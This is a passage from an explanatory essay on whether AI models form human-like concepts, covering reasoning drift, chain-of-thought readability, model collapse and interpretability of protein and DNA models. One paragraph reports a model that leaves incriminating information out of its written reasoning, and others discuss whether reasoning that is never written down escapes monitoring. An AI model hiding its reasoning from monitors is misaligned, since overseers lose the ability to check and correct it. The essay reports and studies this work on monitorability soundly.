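The drift is 2.1 when $q = 0.999$ and 4.9 when $q = 0.999999$, and it grows without limit as $q$ approaches 1, although the wording never changes. Sullivan and Koller reply that if faulty human reasoning reliably led a model to correct answers, its words would have to mean something new. But a model could also write correct reasoning that people can follow.

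Their experiments are more informative about when the wording changes. They trained three small models on school mathematics, using either reinforcement learning or worked examples. Other language models then tried to guess each answer from part of the reasoning, without seeing the question.

| Model | Right answers before training | After reinforcement learning | Readability compared with training on worked examples |
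|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8% | 23% | Lower |
| Gemma 3 1B | 3% | 12% | Lower |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 61% | 79% | About the same |

The first column counts right answers even when the model kept writing afterward. Qwen could already solve most of the problems, and much of its improvement came from learning to stop after the answer. Llama and Gemma had to learn more, and their wording drifted. Separate runs of these two models also had more trouble using one another's reasoning than runs trained on worked examples did, so the runs seem to have drifted in different directions.

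This fits the idea that new tasks cause drift, but three models are too few to establish it, and Qwen differs from the others in pretraining as well as initial ability. The readers were small language models, which may struggle with text that a person could follow.

### How readable the reasoning has stayed

Large models' reasoning was still easy to read in 2025. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) had the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro grade five models' reasoning on hard problems they had solved. Average readability scores ranged from 97.3% to 99.9%, and scores for including all the necessary steps ranged from 95.3% to 99.4%. DeepSeek-R1 did occasionally switch to Chinese.

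The results are less favourable when reasoning is tested for its usefulness to other models. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave partial reasoning from 12 models to two weaker models, which tried to finish the problems. Reasoning from more accurate models tended to help less (correlation −0.35), though with only 12 models a correlation of this size could easily arise by chance. GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate model, ranked near the bottom for helpfulness, but Kimi-K2-Thinking was also among the most accurate and its reasoning helped the most. A capable model may skip steps that a weaker one needs, as experts do when writing for other experts.

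Models also use some text that people can't follow. Sullivan and Koller describe work by Jose, who found meaningless-looking passages in the reasoning of some leading models. Removing these passages considerably reduced performance, so they contributed to the answers. They might express concepts people lack, or they might be private shorthand for ordinary ones. We can't tell which from how readable the passages are, because readability depends on the words and not on how the model groups things.

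A model's written reasoning can also be readable but incomplete. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, controls its written reasoning better than its predecessor and is less likely to include incriminating information there. OpenAI found no evidence of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text. An earlier OpenAI study, *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, found that most leading reasoning models were fairly easy to monitor, especially when they reasoned for longer.

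Some reasoning never becomes text. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes safety experts' concern about a design called recurrent depth, which runs data through the same layers several times before the model produces the next word. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (Ward, Gould and Woodruff) suggests that models that reason without writing might drift further from human patterns of thought, because human text no longer constrains each step.

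In *OpenAI Astra looped transformers*, Raschka replies that ordinary layers also compute without writing anything, and that a larger model would have the same effect. According to *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki said that Astra can't take substantially more hidden steps in sequence than GPT-4. Nobody in this exchange measured the model's concepts, so the concern about non-human thought remains a conjecture.

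### Whether reinforcement learning creates new concepts

Separate models learn to predict much the same human text in pretraining, but in reinforcement learning each model learns from its own attempts. An accidental early success can make similar attempts more common, which can lead to more successes of the same kind. Some commentators therefore expect models to become less alike, and less like people, as developers use more of their computing power for reinforcement learning. AlphaZero's conflicting opening preferences support this, as does the way Llama and Gemma drifted in separate directions.

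The main reply is that reinforcement learning mostly selects from what a model has already learned in pretraining. If the model solves a problem in 10% of its attempts, 16 attempts have an 81% chance of including at least one success, and training can make that success more common. If it solves the problem once in 10,000 attempts, the chance falls to 0.16%, so the model will hardly ever receive a reward.

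A simple case shows how this selection can preserve human habits. Suppose training maximises the reward minus a penalty, weighted by $\beta$, for moving away from the original model $\pi_0$. The best possible result gives each response $s$ the probability

$$\pi(s) \propto \pi_0(s)\, e^{r(s)/\beta}.$$

All correct responses have the same reward, so their probabilities grow by the same factor. Suppose 8% of a model's responses are correct and readable, 2% are correct but strangely worded, and 90% are wrong. If $e^{1/\beta} = 81$, the shares become 72%, 18% and 10%. The model is now right 90% of the time, but a fifth of its correct responses are still strangely worded.

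In practice, training uses a limited number of attempts, so strange wording can spread by chance. Strange reasoning steps will also spread if they lead to the right answer more often than readable ones. DeepSeek's developers penalized the model for diverging from a reference model, but they replaced the reference model every 400 training steps, so the penalty didn't tie the model permanently to its starting point.

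Sullivan and Koller cite mixed evidence on whether reinforcement learning teaches a model anything new. Yue and colleagues found that it only draws out reasoning the original model can already produce, while Liu and colleagues found new behaviour after training on unfamiliar tasks. Both findings could be right for different tasks. We should expect a model's existing concepts to survive training on tasks it can already sometimes do, and to be more likely to change when it trains on tasks it can't do.

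Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, removed human-written problems as well. They had one language model both set programming tasks and solve them, while the programming language Python checked the answers. Some tasks gave a program and an input and asked for the output, others asked for an input that would produce a given output, and others asked for the program itself. If the model solved a task in a share $\bar r$ of its attempts, it earned

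$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar r = 0 \text{ or } \bar r = 1 \\ 1 - \bar r & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

for having set it. A task that it solved in 2 of 8 attempts earned 0.75, and one that it always or never solved earned nothing. This rewarded the model for setting problems that were difficult but possible.

Practice on these tasks also improved mathematics scores by an average of 10.9 points in a general model and 15.2 in a model specialised in code. The title refers to zero additional data, because both models had already been trained on human text and code. Larger specialised models gained more, with overall improvements of 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points for models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. This suggests that the method depends on what a model learned in pretraining. Unlike AlphaZero, which had to learn what a queen was worth, these models started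 with concepts such as lists, loops and sums.

### What AI-found proofs say about human ideas

Mathematics is a harder test, because a proof of an open problem can't be copied from the training text. Sullivan and Koller write that language models have begun to solve long-standing problems, and cite remarks by nine mathematicians on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture. The conjecture concerned how many pairs of points, among a given number of points in a plane, can be exactly one unit apart.

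Mathematicians might be able to follow such a proof even if its ideas were new to them. A proof has to define anything new in terms that mathematicians already use, so the finished text could look human even if the model found the proof by grouping problems in ways that no mathematician would. Similarly, grandmasters can follow the moves in AlphaZero's plans and still find the choice unnatural.

Researchers could test this by asking mathematicians to group a mixture of human and AI proofs by their main idea, without telling them which were which. If the AI proofs mostly ended up in groups of their own, their ideas would probably be new to people.

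### How learning from model-written text loses rare cases

Text from language models now makes up part of the internet, so new models learn partly from the output of older ones. Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, showed that repeating this process can make models lose information, starting with information about rare cases. This effect is called model collapse.

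Suppose people write 1,000 captions for pictures of birds. Sparrows appear in 500 of them and penguins in 2. A model learns these frequencies exactly and writes 1,000 new captions, a second model learns only from those, and so on. On average, each model's captions match the proportions it learned, but the actual numbers vary by chance. Once a set contains no penguins, no later model can produce a caption that mentions them.

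| Sets of model-written captions so far | Chance that penguins have disappeared |
|---|---|
| 1 | 14% |
| 5 | 54% |
| 10 | 71% |

After ten sets, sparrows would still typically appear in 45% to 55% of the captions, even though the same random variation removes the rare case.

Keeping the human captions limits the loss. Suppose each new model learns from the original captions and all the model-written ones so far. The penguins can't disappear, because the first two captions are always there. The other frequencies also become more stable. If $p_i$ is the share of sparrows after $i$ sets of captions, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the random error in the newest set, then

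$$p_i = p_{i-1} + \frac{\varepsilon_i}{i}.$$

The variance of the total error is therefore proportional to $1 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac19 + \dots$, which never exceeds 1.65. If each set replaces the previous one, the sum is $1 + 1 + 1 + \dots$, which at first grows steadily. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, proved the same limit for linear regression and found that keeping earlier data prevented collapse in language models. Shumailov and colleagues found much less damage when they kept a tenth of the original text.

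### Less varied or less human

In the bird example, the captions become less varied, but the remaining birds are still ones that people described. A model that never reads about penguins would have a narrower concept of a bird. It could still judge sparrows, robins and owls much as people do, so a test with common objects might not show that the model had become less human-like. The loss would be greater for people whose lives and languages are rare in the data. A model could then stay similar to the average internet user while becoming less similar to someone from a Himba village.

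Besides chance, Shumailov and colleagues attribute collapse to errors from the limits of a network's design and training method. These errors may not cancel out, because similar networks can make the same mistake every time. Over many generations, such errors could replace human patterns with the network's own. In one experiment, a model continued a passage about old church architecture, and by the ninth generation its text had become a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. That text is both less varied and less human, since no writer would have connected the subjects this way.

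Shumailov and colleagues measured how well the models predicted real text, which doesn't distinguish a loss of variety from the learner's own biases taking over. Researchers could tell them apart by giving each generation the odd-one-out task and scoring common and rare objects separately. If only variety is disappearing, agreement with people should fall for rare objects such as penguins but not for common ones such as sparrows. Agreement should eventually fall for both if the learner's biases are taking over.

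Developers also rarely train on everything a model writes. They may keep only programs that pass a test, proofs that a computer has checked, or answers that people prefer. This selection can correct errors that would otherwise accumulate, but if the people or programs doing it favour typical text, it can also remove rare cases faster than chance would. Human preferences then continue to influence what later models learn, even if people wrote none of the text.

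## What models learn from scientific measurements

Evolution produced protein sequences and laboratory machines read them, so unlike text written by models, they don't derive from human text. Stakenborg doubts that such data is free of human influence, because people built the machines and chose which organisms to sample, but nobody wrote the sequences for a reader. Models that learn from proteins, genomes, molecules and materials can therefore show which human categories appear without human descriptions. These models don't learn about everyday things such as chairs or dogs, so researchers compare their concepts with those of scientists.

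### Convergence in models of matter

Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared 59 models in *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*. Some read molecules as strings of text, such as "CCO" for ethanol. Others received protein sequences, protein structures or the three-dimensional positions of atoms, and a few were ordinary language models. For most comparisons, the researchers gave the models 50,000 structures from each collection of molecules or materials and recorded the output of the last hidden layer.

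The main measure of similarity was a version of CKA that counts only pairs of items among each other's 25 nearest neighbours in both models. Models that predicted the energy of materials more accurately were more similar to the most accurate model, UMA Medium. The same trend appeared for small molecules, where the best model came from another family, Orb V3.

Shared data explains part of this trend. The test materials came from OMat24, which was also part of UMA's training data, so training on OMat24 could by itself make other models both more accurate on the test and more like UMA. But the trend also held within model families, including among models of different sizes trained on the same data, so shared data is probably not the whole explanation.

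Models given strings agreed less with models given atomic positions than with one another. Even so, the agreement between string and position models was higher than any that Huh and colleagues had found between vision and language models. Edamadaka and colleagues explain that the small molecules in this test were close to their lowest-energy shapes, so a string contains nearly all the relevant information. Protein-sequence models and protein-structure models agreed almost twice as strongly as the best string and position models did.

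The researchers also estimated how many dimensions each representation actually uses. The estimate was about 5 for the simplest molecules and 8 to 10 for the other collections. It varied little between models, but this is weak evidence of convergence because two models can use the same number of dimensions to represent different things.

### Agreement on unfamiliar molecules

The results changed when the models received large molecules unlike the materials most of them had trained on. To study this, Edamadaka and colleagues used a measure called information imbalance. It takes each item's nearest neighbour in model $f$ and finds its rank $r^g$ among the item's neighbours in model $g$. With $N$ items, the score is approximately

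$$\Delta(f \to g) \approx \frac{2}{N}\,\operatorname{mean}\big(r^g \mid r^f = 1\big).$$

With 50,000 items, an average rank of 25,000 gives a score of 1, which means that $f$ can't be used to predict neighbours in $g$. An average rank of 50 gives 0.002. If the score is low in both directions, the two models contain nearly the same information.

| | Familiar materials | Unfamiliar molecules |
|---|---|---|
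| Errors in predicted energy | Smaller | Larger |
| Information in different models | Varied, especially among weak models | Nearly the same, but incomplete |
| Models that resemble each other most | Those with the same training data | Those with the same architecture |

The models therefore shared more information where they performed worse. Similarly, two people who can't read Chinese might both sort characters by the number of strokes, and agree closely without knowing what any of them means. Agreement between models is evidence about the world only if the models are also accurate. The last row fits both Stakenborg, who emphasizes the data when inputs are familiar, and Kulveit, who emphasizes the learner when they are unfamiliar. Edamadaka and colleagues conclude that current models don't yet encode truly universal structure.

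Many of these models also learned from energies calculated with density functional theory (DFT), an approximate way of solving the equations of quantum mechanics, instead of from measurements. Most of the materials models used versions of the same approximation, so they could converge partly on its errors. One model, MACE-OFF, learned from small molecules and a different approximation. It predicted the energies of small molecules well but represented them differently from the other strong models. The researchers think it found a solution that works only for a narrow range of molecules, since Orb V3 did better on a more varied test. MACE-OFF's different training data could also explain why its representations differed.

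### How researchers match features to biology

Protein language models learn from sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. ESM-2, a widely used example, learned by predicting hidden amino acids, which made up about 15% of each sequence. This task can teach a model about a protein's shape because amino acids that touch in the folded protein often change together during evolution, so each helps to predict the other.

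Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, used sparse autoencoders to rewrite each layer of a small version of ESM-2 as 10,240 features. They compared these with 433 categories from Swiss-Prot, a protein database that human experts review. The categories included binding sites, structural patterns and domains, which are sections of a protein with their own structure or function. For each feature and category, they calculated

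$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Precision, $P$, is the share of the amino acids the feature marks that belong to the category. Recall, $R$, is the share of the category's domains in which the feature marks at least one amino acid. One feature marked only two positions in each tyrosine recombinase domain, which is hundreds of amino acids long. It marked 1.1% of the amino acids but found every domain, so its $F_1$ is 1 when recall is measured by domain and 0.02 when it is measured by amino acid.

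A feature matched a category if $F_1$ exceeded 0.5 in two separate sets of proteins. This rule is fairly generous, because a feature that finds every domain can pass even if nearly two thirds of the amino acids it marks lie outside the category.

Up to 2,548 features in a layer of ESM-2 matched categories, covering up to 143 of them. When Simon and Zou shuffled the model's weights and repeated the analysis, no features matched these categories, although hundreds still matched single types of amino acid. The more complex matches therefore depend on what ESM-2 learned.

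*Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applies the same method to a much larger version of ESM-2. *Sparse Autoencoders for Single-Cell Models* similarly analyzes Geneformer and scGPT, which learned from measurements of gene activity in individual cells.

| Model | Categories compared | Categories found | Features with a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESM-2, 8 million parameters (Simon and Zou) | 433 | Up to 143 | Under 20% across layers |
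| ESM-2, 8 million parameters (later study) | 476 | 72 to 95 | At most 4% |
| ESM-2, 3 billion parameters (later study) | 476 | 233 | At most 13% |
| Geneformer and scGPT | Five databases | Not given | 29% to 59% |

For the later study, the last column is an upper limit, calculated from the number of matching feature-category pairs and a list of 20,480 features. The larger model had features matching about half of the human categories, but most of its features still had no match. The share of human categories found in the model is therefore much larger than the share of its features that match a human category.

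The share of matching features also depends on the autoencoder, as the two results for the small ESM-2 suggest. Biohub's *ESMC Sparse Autoencoders*, a guide to tools for the newer protein model ESMC, explains that a short list of features might include one for all metal-binding sites, while a longer list might have separate features for zinc fingers, iron-sulfur clusters and calcium-binding loops. Researchers choose the length of the list, so the share isn't a fixed property of the model.

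### Features in a model of DNA

Evo 2, a model from the Arc Institute, was trained on DNA from all domains of life. The interpretability company Goodfire found features in the model that correspond to stretches of DNA that code for proteins, RNA molecules that help build proteins, and the boundaries between coding and non-coding parts of genes. Other features correspond to common protein shapes, such as helices and sheets, although the model was trained only on DNA. Goodfire's *Interpreting Evo 2* presents these as examples and does not report what share of all features correspond to biological concepts like these. The researchers focused on layer 26 because its biological features looked most interesting on first inspection, so that layer may not be typical of the model.

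One feature seemed to detect prophages, which are viral DNA inside the genomes of bacteria and similar microbes. *LAMBDA*, a test of how well DNA models find prophages, measured this feature's activity in other genomes. In some, the feature clearly marked the prophages, but in others it was noisy or active outside them. The feature scored 0.636 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, while a classifier trained on Evo 2's representations scored 0.680. The name "prophage" is therefore only approximate.

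### Why familiar features are easiest to name

Researchers name a feature by comparing it with categories they already have, so the named features aren't a fair sample. Suppose a fraction $p$ of a model's features correspond to known categories, and researchers manage to name a fraction $a$ of those but only a fraction $b$ of the others. The share of named features that look familiar is

$$\frac{pa}{pa + (1-p)b}.$$

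If $p = 0.3$, $a = 0.8$ and $b = 0.05$, this share is 87%, although only 30% of all the features are familiar.

An unmatched feature isn't necessarily alien, because databases are incomplete and people have catalogued some kinds of pattern very slowly. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* notes that the main database of short functional motifs contained only about 350 as of 2025, because identifying one takes laborious experiments. One feature in Simon and Zou's analysis detected a kind of helix that biologists know well but Swiss-Prot doesn't label.

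To describe more features, Simon and Zou gave the language model Claude examples of proteins that activated each feature to different degrees. Claude then used its descriptions to predict the feature's activity in other proteins. The median correlation between predicted and real activity was 0.72 across 1,200 features. Descriptions worked almost as well for features that matched Swiss-Prot poorly, so many of those features are understandable. However, Simon and Zou also gave Claude information from Swiss-Prot about each protein, and they left out features that were strongly active in too few proteins.

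The method used to describe a model's features can determine the result, as the newer model ESMC shows. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (Hu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5 agents wrote descriptions for all 16,384 features in one list. Eleven familiar categories, such as binding sites and structural motifs, cover 98% of them. But Biohub explains that the automated system maps features onto known biology from protein databases. Such a system would describe every feature even if some had no human counterpart.

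*Sparse Autoencoders for Single-Cell Models* switched off features in Geneformer one at a time and measured the effect on later layers. Of the 20 most connected features, 40% had no label, compared with 41% to 71% of all features. The most connected features were therefore labelled at least as often as the rest, although the paper argues that the features that matter most to a model are disproportionately unlabelled. The result still shows that a study restricted to labelled features would miss some important ones.

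Comparing models before naming their features reduces this problem. *Structure tokens sharpen the feature vocabulary of protein language models* matched features between ESM-2, which reads only sequences, and ESM-3, which also uses protein structures. It found counterparts for 78% of the features, compared with 14.2% by chance. Shared features identified functional sites much better than the others, scoring 0.925 against 0.661, where 0.5 is chance. The features that both models learn therefore tend to be the ones biologists find useful. But both models learned from protein sequences, so the features they share may also reflect which proteins people collected.

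### The search for new biology

Unnamed features could point to discoveries, but so far the studies have found only possible new categories and missing database labels. They have not confirmed a new category by experiment. In the clearest case, a feature that marks one position in a pattern called the Nudix box was highly active in a protein that had no Nudix label in the Swiss-Prot database. Simon and Zou found the pattern listed for that protein in another database, InterPro. The model had helped them find a label missing from Swiss-Prot, but the category was already known.

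Another feature suggested where certain bacterial enzymes bind sugar molecules and magnesium. Simon and Zou say these proposals need further validation and describe their new motifs only as potential ones. The Cognitive Revolution's *Breakthroughs in AI for Biology*, a podcast episode, credits the work with at least one entirely new motif, but the more cautious wording fits the evidence better. In a different protein model, *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* found features that point to new candidates for amino acids that may help small antibodies withstand heat. Laboratory tests would be needed to show whether changing those amino acids affects stability.

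AlphaZero's chess concepts were easier to check than concepts from biology models, because grandmasters could try them on new puzzles. In biology, each proposed concept may need its own experiment, because a plausible description isn't enough to confirm it. MIT News quotes a researcher who expects people to learn new biology by looking inside these models once they become much more powerful.

### Real structure or human categories

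When a protein model's features match biologists' categories, both may reflect real structure in proteins. The match could also come from the choices people made in collecting data and naming features. ESM-2 was not trained on Swiss-Prot's labels, so they can't have put a category into the model. They affect only which of its features people recognise. The choice of proteins does affect training, and so do the approximations used to calculate energies for models of matter.

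Enzymes provide some evidence for the first explanation. Biologists sort them into seven classes by the reactions they speed up, and divide each class into subclasses. Hu and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict an enzyme's class from ESMC's features, leaving one subclass out of training at a time. It placed enzymes from the missing subclass in the right class 47.7% of the time, compared with 26.6% for a method based on short pieces of sequence. Accuracy was 68% for hydrolases, which often share similar chemical machinery, but only 23% for isomerases, which people group by the type of reaction. Lyases had fewer examples than isomerases but reached 47%, so the number of examples doesn't explain the difference. ESMC's features seem to match human classes better when the members of a class share physical parts.

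A test based on dates would separate the effect of annotations more clearly. Researchers could train a model only on sequences available in 2010, remove every feature that matches a category known at the time, and compare the remaining features with categories that biologists later established by experiment. If these features matched the later categories much more often than features from a model with shuffled weights did, the model would have found groups that people had not yet named in 2010, which databases from 2010 couldn't explain.

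To test the effect of data selection, researchers could train two copies of one network on equal numbers of protein sequences, one set from the most studied organisms and the other from unsorted samples of soil and seawater. They would then match the copies' features by their activity on the same proteins, without using names. If familiar categories were much weaker in the second copy, human selection would explain part of the agreement with biology. This test wouldn't remove the influence of instruments, because both sets would still come from the same kinds of sequencing machine. For models of matter, researchers could train copies on energies calculated with different approximations and check whether their representations become more alike as their predictions get closer to laboratory measurements.
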